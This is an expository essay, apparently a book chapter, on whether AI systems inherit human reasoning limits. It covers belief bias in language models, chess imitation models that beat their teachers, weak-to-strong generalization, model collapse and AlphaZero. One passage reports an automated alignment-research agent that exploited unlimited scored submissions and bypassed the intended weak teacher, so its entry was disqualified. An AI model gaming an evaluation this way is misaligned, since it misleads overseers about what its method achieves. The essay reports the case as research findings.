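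Poddar and colleagues also wonder whether language models are becoming formal reasoning engines, since some models scored far higher on validity than on believability. But they asked the models only whether each conclusion followed, then compared the same answers with a list of which conclusions were believable. A model that answered correctly would therefore disagree with that list whenever logic and belief conflicted.

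Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was told to ignore plausibility and work through an invalid syllogism about birds and cows. The model called it "a classic example of a valid deductive argument", apparently because birds are not cows, and its written steps supported that answer.

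Training a model to reason at length seems to help more than asking it to, although the evidence is limited. *DERELAB* (2026) tests default reasoning, the kind Cyc relied on. It measures confirmation bias, the tendency to stick to an earlier conclusion when new evidence goes against it. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Switching on extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but this result comes from a single model.

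Researchers are still working on the problem. A public competition in 2026 scored systems on 960 syllogisms and divided each system's accuracy by a penalty that grew with its content effect. One entry, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), added formal verification to a language model, much as Lenat and Marcus had wanted to do with Cyc.

### Where the biases come from

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for content effects. A model might copy them from training text that contains people's faulty judgements about strange or unbelievable premises. Or it might develop them for the same reason people do, because beliefs about the world usually help. Most text is about believable situations, so a model that uses its knowledge of the world predicts text better.

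A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the second explanation. Suppose that 80% of the arguments with believable conclusions in a body of text are valid, and that a model classifies arguments as valid or invalid from their form alone with 70% reliability. Out of 100 arguments with believable conclusions, 24 would be valid but look invalid to the model (30% of 80), and 14 would be invalid and look invalid (70% of 20). When an argument with a believable conclusion looks invalid, the better guess is therefore still "valid", with a probability of 24/38, or about 63%. If the model's reliability rose to 95%, the numbers would change to 4 and 19, and the better guess would be "invalid".

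On this account, models can show belief bias without copying anyone's mistakes. Content should also matter less on easy problems and in more capable models, which fits two of the findings above. But copying could produce much the same pattern if capable models learned to ignore poor examples. Some models do outperform the people they imitate, as the chess examples in the next section show.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky investigated which stage of training the biases come from. They took pretrained models whose fine-tuned versions had different patterns of bias, and swapped the fine-tuning data between them. Fine-tuning is the later training on a much smaller set of instructions and good answers. If the biases came from this stage, they should have moved with the data. The researchers measured more than 30 cognitive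 biases and repeated the fine-tuning with different random starting points to see how much the results varied by chance.

The biases depended mostly on pretraining. Two models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning data had more similar biases than two models that shared only their fine-tuning data. This is compatible with the study by Lampinen and colleagues, in which instruction-tuned models showed no consistent difference in content effects. But fine-tuning can still matter. *Instructed to Bias*, an earlier paper by Itzhak and colleagues, found that several biases, including belief bias, were stronger in instruction-tuned models.

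The swap identifies the training stage responsible, but it does not isolate the effect of the text, because the pretrained models' network design, training procedure and training text all varied together. To find out whether models copy human errors, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text with and without those errors. Lampinen and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind.

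### Errors that people do not share

Training on human text causes some errors that people do not make. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that because language models learn to guess probable text, they would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

One of their tests used a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. It also did much better with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide jokes and spoilers, than with rarer shifts that are no harder to apply. A person in a hurry might also guess a familiar word, but someone who patiently worked through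 the letters would not find one shift so much harder than another.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. It did far better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But reinforcement learning had only weakened the effect of its earlier training on text. o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was probable text, and it used more intermediate steps when the answer was improbable.

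These errors come from the learning goal as much as from the data. People wrote the text, and people decided that the network should predict it, but nobody who wrote the text reasons in this way. A machine can therefore inherit a limit from human choices rather than from human reasoning.

Noam Chomsky has argued that we can learn nothing about human language from language models, because they can learn impossible languages, ones that no child could acquire, as easily as real ones. An impossible language might, for example, show whether a verb is singular or plural with a marker placed exactly four words after it. Human languages do not have rules based on counting words like this. If Chomsky is right, a network trained on human speech has a quite different inductive bias from a child's, even if both end up producing good English.

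Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small versions of GPT-2 on English and on altered forms of English, some with shuffled words and others with counting rules like the one above. The networks learned ordinary English more efficiently. Imry Ziv and colleagues used the same method with more languages and more kinds of alteration in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), and reached the opposite conclusion. In most cases GPT-2 learned the altered language as easily as the real one, and no measure they tried separated possible languages from impossible ones overall. The second study is stronger evidence because it covers more languages, but it tested only one small, old type of network.

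The dispute continues. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to 25 commentaries on their earlier article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) list which languages models can learn well as a subject for further work. Both are parties to the dispute, having co-authored the study by Kallini and colleagues. They describe an older result that helps explain why the dispute is hard to settle. To turn "The dog that has barked is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the main verb to the front: "Is the dog that has barked hungry?" A learner following the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary would instead produce "Has the dog that barked is hungry?" In 2018, recurrent networks, a design that came before the transformer, learned a rule of this simpler kind. In 2025, researchers trained networks on the same data with a different goal, and those networks learned the rule that people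 use. Which rule a network learns therefore depends partly on the goal that people set for it, so testing one training method does not establish what networks would learn under others.

### Whose reasoning

If language models inherit habits of thought, they may inherit more from some people than from others. Sutherlin's complaint that "human" often means one fairly uniform group applies to text too, because people in rich countries write much of the internet, and much of it is in English.

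Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT models with people in 65 countries in *Which Humans?* (2023). Part of the comparison used the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as religion, trust and politics. The models' answers were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70.

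Researchers have also given language models a psychological test of how people group things. Given a dog, a rabbit and a carrot, some people pair the dog with the rabbit because both are animals, and others pair the rabbit with the carrot because rabbits eat carrots. Psychologists call the first style analytic and the second holistic, and the analytic style is more common in Western countries. The models tended towards the analytic style. Neither answer is wrong, so a machine could inherit a way of thinking here without inheriting an error.

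Models have absorbed more than one culture, however. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang found in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025) that GPT's answers in Chinese were more holistic than its answers in English and placed more weight on a person's relations to other people. The Chinese model ERNIE showed the same difference. Yan Tao and colleagues found in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024) that GPT's stated values were by default closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When they told the newer models to answer as someone from a particular place, the answers moved closer to local survey results for at least 71% of the countries and territories tested.

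A model's default answer reflects only part of what it has learned, but users get that answer unless they ask for another point of view. For countries that appear less in the training text, the model may be reproducing what outsiders have written about them.

### Similar errors and different causes

All this work compares answers, and similar answers can come from different processes. Several researchers who replied to Futrell and Mahowald make this point about language. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. A network may match people in what it computes but differ in its steps and physical parts. Futrell and Mahowald accept the distinction but answer that researchers can still use networks to form hypotheses about the brain. For instance, some artificial networks have turned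 out to be strikingly similar to the brain's visual system.

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models 724 series of numbers and asked them to explain the pattern in each. Their paper, *The Idola Tribus of AI*, takes its title from the philosopher Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people suppose more order in the world than they find. All the models explained every arithmetic series correctly. But given random numbers, such as 54, 1, 78, 7 and 49, they often invented rules that did not fit the numbers. An answer counted as a success if it gave a rule that fit the numbers or said the series was random. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 52% of the random series, GPT-4.1 on 8% and Meta's Llama 3.3 on none.

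Ishikawa and colleagues place the models' tendency to see order in random numbers among the biases that models inherit from human writing. They may be right, but their experiment cannot show this because it compared the models only with each other. A simpler possible explanation is that the models were following instructions. The prompt was "Please explain the regularity in the following number series", which implies that there is one. Even a person with no tendency to see order in random numbers might look for a rule out of politeness. A smaller concern is that the researchers used o3 to grade all the answers, including its own, after it had matched their own judgements best in a trial.

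In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) looked for differences underlying similar biases in people and language models. Psychologists often distinguish fast, associative thinking from slower, deliberate thinking, and attribute stereotypes mainly to fast thinking. The researchers represented fast thinking with a network of free associations, such as "doctor" with "sick" and "hospital". They represented slow thinking with two networks, one linking words to their definitions and the other linking words to their categories. They built one set of three networks from human material and one from the answers of each of two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Then they measured how strongly gender was linked to stereotyped words in each network.

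In the human data, the networks representing slow thinking showed less gender bias, but the models showed no consistent relation between the two. Abramski and colleagues conclude that whatever restrains bias in people works differently in these models, even where the biases look alike. But their human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a dictionary-like database compiled by specialists, while the free associations came from thousands of ordinary volunteers. The lower bias on the human side may therefore partly reflect careful editing. A stronger test would collect definitions and associations from the same volunteers, or examine the calculations inside the models. Kim, Valentino and Freitas did the latter for syllogisms in 2025 and, as Poddar and colleagues report, found that belief biases contaminate the reasoning mechanism.

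## Chess models that outplay the players they imitate

The premise that a system cannot exceed its source is most plausible for a system that only copies. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the usual view that an imitation learner repeats its expert's mistakes and, without a reward or other correcting signal, has "no mechanism to improve beyond the expert's limitations". Chess is a good test of this view because players have numerical ratings and researchers can exclude all strong players' games from the training data.

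In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small transformers, called ChessFormers, on games from the free chess website Lichess, where an average player is rated about 1500. Each model learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

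Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, although in one place the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. By the usual formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95%. The model capped at 1500 did no better than its cap.

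### How copying becomes voting

The two successful models beat their teachers only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks from the options it has learned. At temperature 1, it picks each move as often as its training suggests people would play it. At a lower temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours the most likely move. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two players who make different mistakes. With invented numbers, it works like this:

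| | Good move | Blunder A | Blunder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Second player | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Model at temperature 0.5 | 47% | 26% | 26% |
| Model at temperature 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |

At 0.001, the lowest temperature in the experiment, this model would play the good move practically every time, though both players usually blunder.

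At temperature 1 the ceiling premise is actually a theorem, provided that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. A perfect copy of *k* players then has an average score of

R(copy) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k,

and an average cannot be higher than the best of the scores that went into it. Lowering the temperature teaches the network nothing more about chess. It only changes how the network uses what it has learned.

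In *Transcendence*, a blog post about the same work, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare this to a beginner playing in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players who shout suggestions. Some will miss that the queen is under attack, but most will notice, so a beginner who always plays the loudest suggestion avoids most blunders.

In the standard calculation for voting, judges answer a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. If each of three judges is right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, this rises to about 98%. But if each of three judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, which is worse than any one of them.

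The good move in the table won with only 40% because the players' errors were split between two blunders. If both players had preferred the same blunder, the model would have played it almost every time at a low temperature. Voting therefore removes scattered errors and strengthens shared ones. For example, most people accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, so a group deciding by majority vote would nearly always accept it.

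### Where the chess models gained

Weak players often play reasonably for a while and then lose the game with one bad move, so a vote should help most in a few critical positions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 games by the model capped at 1000, using Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

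The researchers think the failure at 1500 happened because better players differ less in their mistakes. A 1000-rated player may play roughly like a 1500-rated player who blunders at random, but the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Players did vary less in their choice of moves as the rating cap rose. The researchers could only measure this in positions that came up many times, mainly in openings and endgames, because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique.

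I would be cautious about this explanation, though, because all three models ended up near 1500.

A limit in the networks would produce the same pattern, since they were small and had to play without being given the board position. But the effect also occurs outside ChessFormer. Maia 1, an earlier network of a different design, learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500.

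### Other ways to exceed the data

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this kind of voting "skill denoising" and add two more ways an imitator can beat everyone it imitates. They tested all three by training language models on simulated experts' writing about a fictional world, so the models could not have learned the facts beforehand.

Skill denoising requires many experts who write about the same things and make independent mistakes. In one test, each of 100 experts got only a fifth of the facts right, but a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the right answer was usually the most common one.

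In "skill selection", the experts know different things, and each writes mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 50% of the time, and a doctor the reverse. Each averages 70% over the two subjects. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the mixture will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, even at temperature 1. If they write equal amounts about both subjects, the model falls back to 70%. For two experts *a* and *b*, the general requirement is that the average over all questions of

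(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)

must be positive, where *r* is how well an expert answers a question and *g* is that expert's share of the text about it. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and with enough experts the model became nearly perfect.

"Skill generalization" means answering questions that no single expert could answer. One expert may know who directed a film and another where that person was born, but neither can say where the film's director was born. A model trained on both experts' facts got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It needed training examples that showed how to combine two facts, and its accuracy rose steadily with more of these examples, up to the 80,000 available. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right, because each step was then something one of the experts knew.

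### Students that know more than their teachers

A student can also beat its teacher because it already knows more. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. A model at the level of GPT-2 labelled a set of examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers then trained GPT-4 on those labels. They measured success as

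gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is how well the student does when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and the weakest teachers produced almost no gain. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10%.

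GPT-4 had learned from a huge amount of human text before it saw any of these labels. Burns and colleagues say that the teacher only has to bring out what the student already knows. The student therefore exceeded its teacher, but not necessarily the people who wrote its pretraining text. It also copied some of the teacher's mistakes, and when the gap between the two models was large, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training. With unlimited labels, it should imitate the teacher perfectly and so do no better than the teacher.

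Later theory connects this to voting. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that a student can always improve on a teacher whose error is mostly variance, the part that depends on which examples the teacher saw. Such errors are scattered, and a suitable student smooths them out. Systematic errors are more dangerous. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong labels can make the student's learning fail altogether when the test differs from the training data.

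Practical results have improved, at least for small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models from the Qwen family. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

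The 97% also needs care, because the agents could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and see the score for each, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The scores came from the correct labels, so they gave the agents some information that the weak teacher did not have. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and used a majority vote instead. The researchers disqualified that entry.

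### Models that learn from models

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that training models indiscriminately on the output of earlier models causes irreversible defects, and that the rare parts of the original data disappear. They called this model collapse. Models might be trained this way if AI-written text fills the web.

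Rare openings can disappear when each model trains on games generated by the previous one. Suppose that 1% of human games use a certain opening, and that a model which has learned this frequency exactly generates 100 games to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the opening is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the opening would be missing from the training data of the successor and every later model in the chain. At a very low temperature, the opening would disappear in the first round because the model would always choose a more common one. The low temperature that helped ChessFormer outplay the people it imitated would therefore make its games poor training data for the next model, because they would contain almost no disagreement to average out.

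The main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), found that collapse no longer occurs if developers add the generated data to the original human data instead of replacing it. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persists even with mixed data. It also cites an argument that keeping the old data only delays collapse, so each round of training may need fresh human data.

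Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the term for error that grows without limit. A model can avoid that and still end up worse than one trained on human data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes this as a known result of letting generated data accumulate. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) gives the current position, which is that collapse is inevitable with purely generated data, even a small proportion of generated data can cause it, and a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable. The dispute is now mostly about how much real data is enough and whether it has to be new.

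### Better play and new ideas

A system that copies people can surpass the best of them, so the ceiling premise fails if "source" means any one person. It is harder to say whether such a system can go beyond what those people collectively know. ChessFormer must often have played moves that nobody in its data had played in the same position, since most positions after about the fifteenth move are new. But a new move can still apply a familiar idea, and a rating of 1500 is only average on Lichess. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

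Voting can remove good ideas. If one player in a hundred sees a brilliant sacrifice and the rest prefer a safe move, a low temperature removes the sacrifice along with the blunders. Combining facts from several experts works better because it can produce a conclusion none of them had reached, but at least one of them must already know each fact. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their classification leaves out what they call "skill discovery".

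None of these experiments tested for new ideas, so the results don't rule them out. But denoising, selection and combination all work on material the teachers supplied, so they offer no obvious way to produce an idea that every teacher lacks. A learner that plays against itself can also learn from the result of each game, which can show that a move works even if no person has thought of it.

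## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Google's AI company DeepMind built a series of Go programs that each relied less on human material than the one before, which makes the series a good test of the origin premise.

The first program, AlphaGo, learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing that move. A system that only copied people would almost never have played it, and the low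 temperature that helped ChessFormer would have made the move even rarer. But AlphaGo also looked ahead and evaluated the resulting positions with a second network, which had learned from self-play which positions lead to a win. A program can therefore start from human games and go beyond what they show if it has another way to tell good moves from bad ones.

DeepMind's later programs did without more and more of the human contribution:

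| Program | Human games | Hand-made features of the position | Rules supplied for looking ahead | Played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | No | Go, chess, shogi, Atari video games |

MuZero learned to predict how a game would develop, so it could look ahead without a copy of the rules. It still received a list of the legal moves in the actual position and the result of each game.

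### How the programs teach themselves

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training as a loop. A neural network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for every possible move and a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). At first its weights are random, so both outputs are useless.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which plays out possible continuations in its memory. The search has to divide its time between moves that already look good and moves it has hardly tried. It therefore gives each move a score, which is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far plus a bonus:

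bonus = c × P × √(all tries so far) / (1 + tries of this move),

where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *c* is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. With invented numbers, *c* = 1 and 100 tries so far, the scores might look like this:

| Move | Network's probability | Tries | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
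| B | 30% | 16 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| C | 10% | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The search tries C next, although the network gave it a low probability. If C keeps leading to good positions, its average value rises and the search returns to it more often. After 1,600 tries, the number AlphaGo Zero used for each move, the count might be 400 for A, 80 for B and 1,120 for C. The search now gives C a probability of 70%, compared with the network's 10%.

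The program plays the game to the end in this way, against itself, and then trains the network on the record. For each position the training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *v* is the value the network predicted, *z* is the actual result (1 or −1), *p* stands for the network's move probabilities and *π* for those of the search. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64. The second term is about 1.80 in the example and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. The improved network then guides the next search, which produces still better moves to learn from.

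The network thus learns to imitate its own play as improved by search. Two features of the loop work against the model collapse that this might seem to invite. The search and the game's final result correct the network's estimates, so each round of data is better than the network that produced it. To keep rare moves from disappearing, the designers also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of every search, with a weight of 25%. The program might therefore try any move, but the search could still reject the bad ones.

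### The results

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. This version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had used human games and hand-made features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

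The 100–0 score exaggerates the disadvantage of learning from human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate comparison, Silver and colleagues trained old and new network designs on the same games. Changing the type of layer added over 600 rating points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. After its longer training run, AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee, so the new design could account for most of the difference. Master is a fairer comparison because it shared the new design and learning method, and it was rated 327 points below AlphaGo Zero. Even this gap does not isolate the effect of human games, since Master also kept the hand-made features.

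The most informative experiment compared two networks of the same design. One learned by self-play, and the other learned to predict the moves in human games from an online Go server. The second network predicted 60.4% of the human moves correctly, a record at the time, and was the stronger player at first. But the self-taught network beat it within 24 hours of training, despite being worse at predicting human moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that the self-taught network may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

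AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that AlphaZero beat the strongest earlier programs for both games, which depended on rules of thumb written for each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish examined about 70 million. AlphaZero won with far less search because it had learned which moves were worth examining. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson in that learning replaced hand-written chess knowledge. The same method works for different games, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well and has to start again from random weights.

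### What people still supplied

In "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge," Silver and colleagues list the human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did use. The program had the complete rules, including the legal moves in every position and how to score a finished game. Its network took in the board as a 19-by-19 image, so its structure matched the grid. The program also used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected.

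That list covers only what someone would have to replace to teach the program another game. People had also invented the tree search, borrowed the network design from image recognition, and decided that a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Every layer used convolution, which Brooks had cited as an example of human ingenuity. However, an automatic procedure, rather than human reasoning, chose the search settings by testing which ones led to the best play.

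AlphaGo Zero eliminated one of the five routes of inheritance, human data, and most of another, hand-written knowledge. The other three remained, and the rules contributed more than a short list suggests. Turing had pointed out that a teacher can convey little through reward alone. At one bit per game, the results of 4.9 million games total about 600 kilobytes. The search supplied much more information, a full set of recommended move probabilities for every position, and it could do so only because it had an exact copy of the rules to calculate with.

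### Rediscovering human knowledge

AlphaGo Zero learned much of what people already knew about Go. After three hours of training, it played greedily for captures, like a beginner. After 19 hours, its moves took account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It also rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals learn. At one stage, the corner sequence it played most often was an invasion common among professionals, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation.

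AlphaGo Zero sometimes learned things in a different order from humans. It learned about ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them almost at once. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group that keeps running away, often right across the board.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They needed exact definitions of these concepts and took many from an older version of Stockfish, whose programmers had written formulas for concepts such as king safety. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Then they used a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a concept by multiplying each number in the network's representation by a weight and adding up the results. If a probe works on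 positions that weren't used to fit it, the representation contains the information in an easily usable form.

The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept and layer at many points during training. The probes did badly on the untrained network. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. Across the network's 20 layers, accuracy usually stopped rising by the tenth, so the later layers may have been choosing moves or computing features the researchers had no name for. For a few concepts, accuracy fell later in training. For example, as AlphaZero grew stronger, its representation of threats first moved towards Stockfish's formula and then away from it.

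None of these concepts can have come from human games, since AlphaZero never saw any. People invented the rules of chess, but those rules don't mention "king safety". AlphaZero most likely learned the concepts because they are useful to any chess player, human or machine. A queen can attack more squares than a pawn, for example, so keeping track of queens helps any player win. A machine may therefore share a concept with people without having inherited it from them. This also weakens the argument that when language models make the same errors as people, those errors have the same origin.

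A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to define, and it can show that information is present in the network but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's openings during training with the history of human chess. AlphaZero did not retrace that history, and early in training it tried a wider variety of moves than people had.

The drift away from human concepts is sharper in another chess network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations alien. They may be, but the deeper layers would also encode less about the centre if they had already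 turned the position into a choice of move.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

If AlphaZero has concepts that people lack, a probe for human concepts will never find them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore started from the machine's own decisions. They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position and a line that it considered and rejected. Then they looked for a direction *v* in the network's representation for which

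v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step, where *z* is the list of numbers that represents the position. They also required *v* to use as few of those numbers as possible. Such a direction is a candidate for the reason behind the plan.

Many candidate concepts will be meaningless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They kept a concept only if example positions helped another AI program that lacked the concept improve at similar positions. To test for novelty, they compared how the network represented positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In two of the later layers, AlphaZero's games varied along more independent directions than the human games did, and the researchers kept concepts that lay along directions the human games did not cover. This definition of "new" is reasonable but not neutral, because the network used for the comparison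 had learned from AlphaZero's kind of game.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

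Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts from examples like this. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first solved positions unaided, then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played. Afterwards they found AlphaZero's choices more often. The researchers tested only four players and compared them with their own earlier attempts, so some of the gain could come from the players getting used to this type of puzzle. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as playing better chess.

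According to Schut and colleagues, the concepts often combined known chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They suspect that people learn early which ideas belong to which positions and then stop considering the others. If they are right, AlphaZero's advantage comes less from new ideas than from not having learned to rule out familiar ones. ChessFormer still could not have gained this advantage by voting, since most strong players would have continued the attack on the king.

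### How Go players changed

In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

Players soon had similar programs at home. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program of this type appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher. Younger players gained more. The programs probably caused the change. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to them and did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

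In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined whether Go players were simply memorising the machine's openings by checking if their moves were new as well as good. After the programs arrived, people made more novel moves, and novelty was associated with better decisions. This is a correlation, but it suggests that seeing the programs break old conventions encouraged people to experiment.

The break with tradition was also less complete than Ke's remark implies. Researchers compared the moves in three centuries of human games with those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The moves matched more and more often over time, with a steep rise after 2017. Before then, people had evidently been moving toward the program's choices on their own, though much more slowly.

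### The blind spot in KataGo

Self-taught programs also make mistakes that people do not. KataGo learns Go by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, although its designer gave it extra information about the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it played Go badly by normal standards.

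In its most effective attack, the attacking program builds a small living group, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if its ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it in 2023 to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

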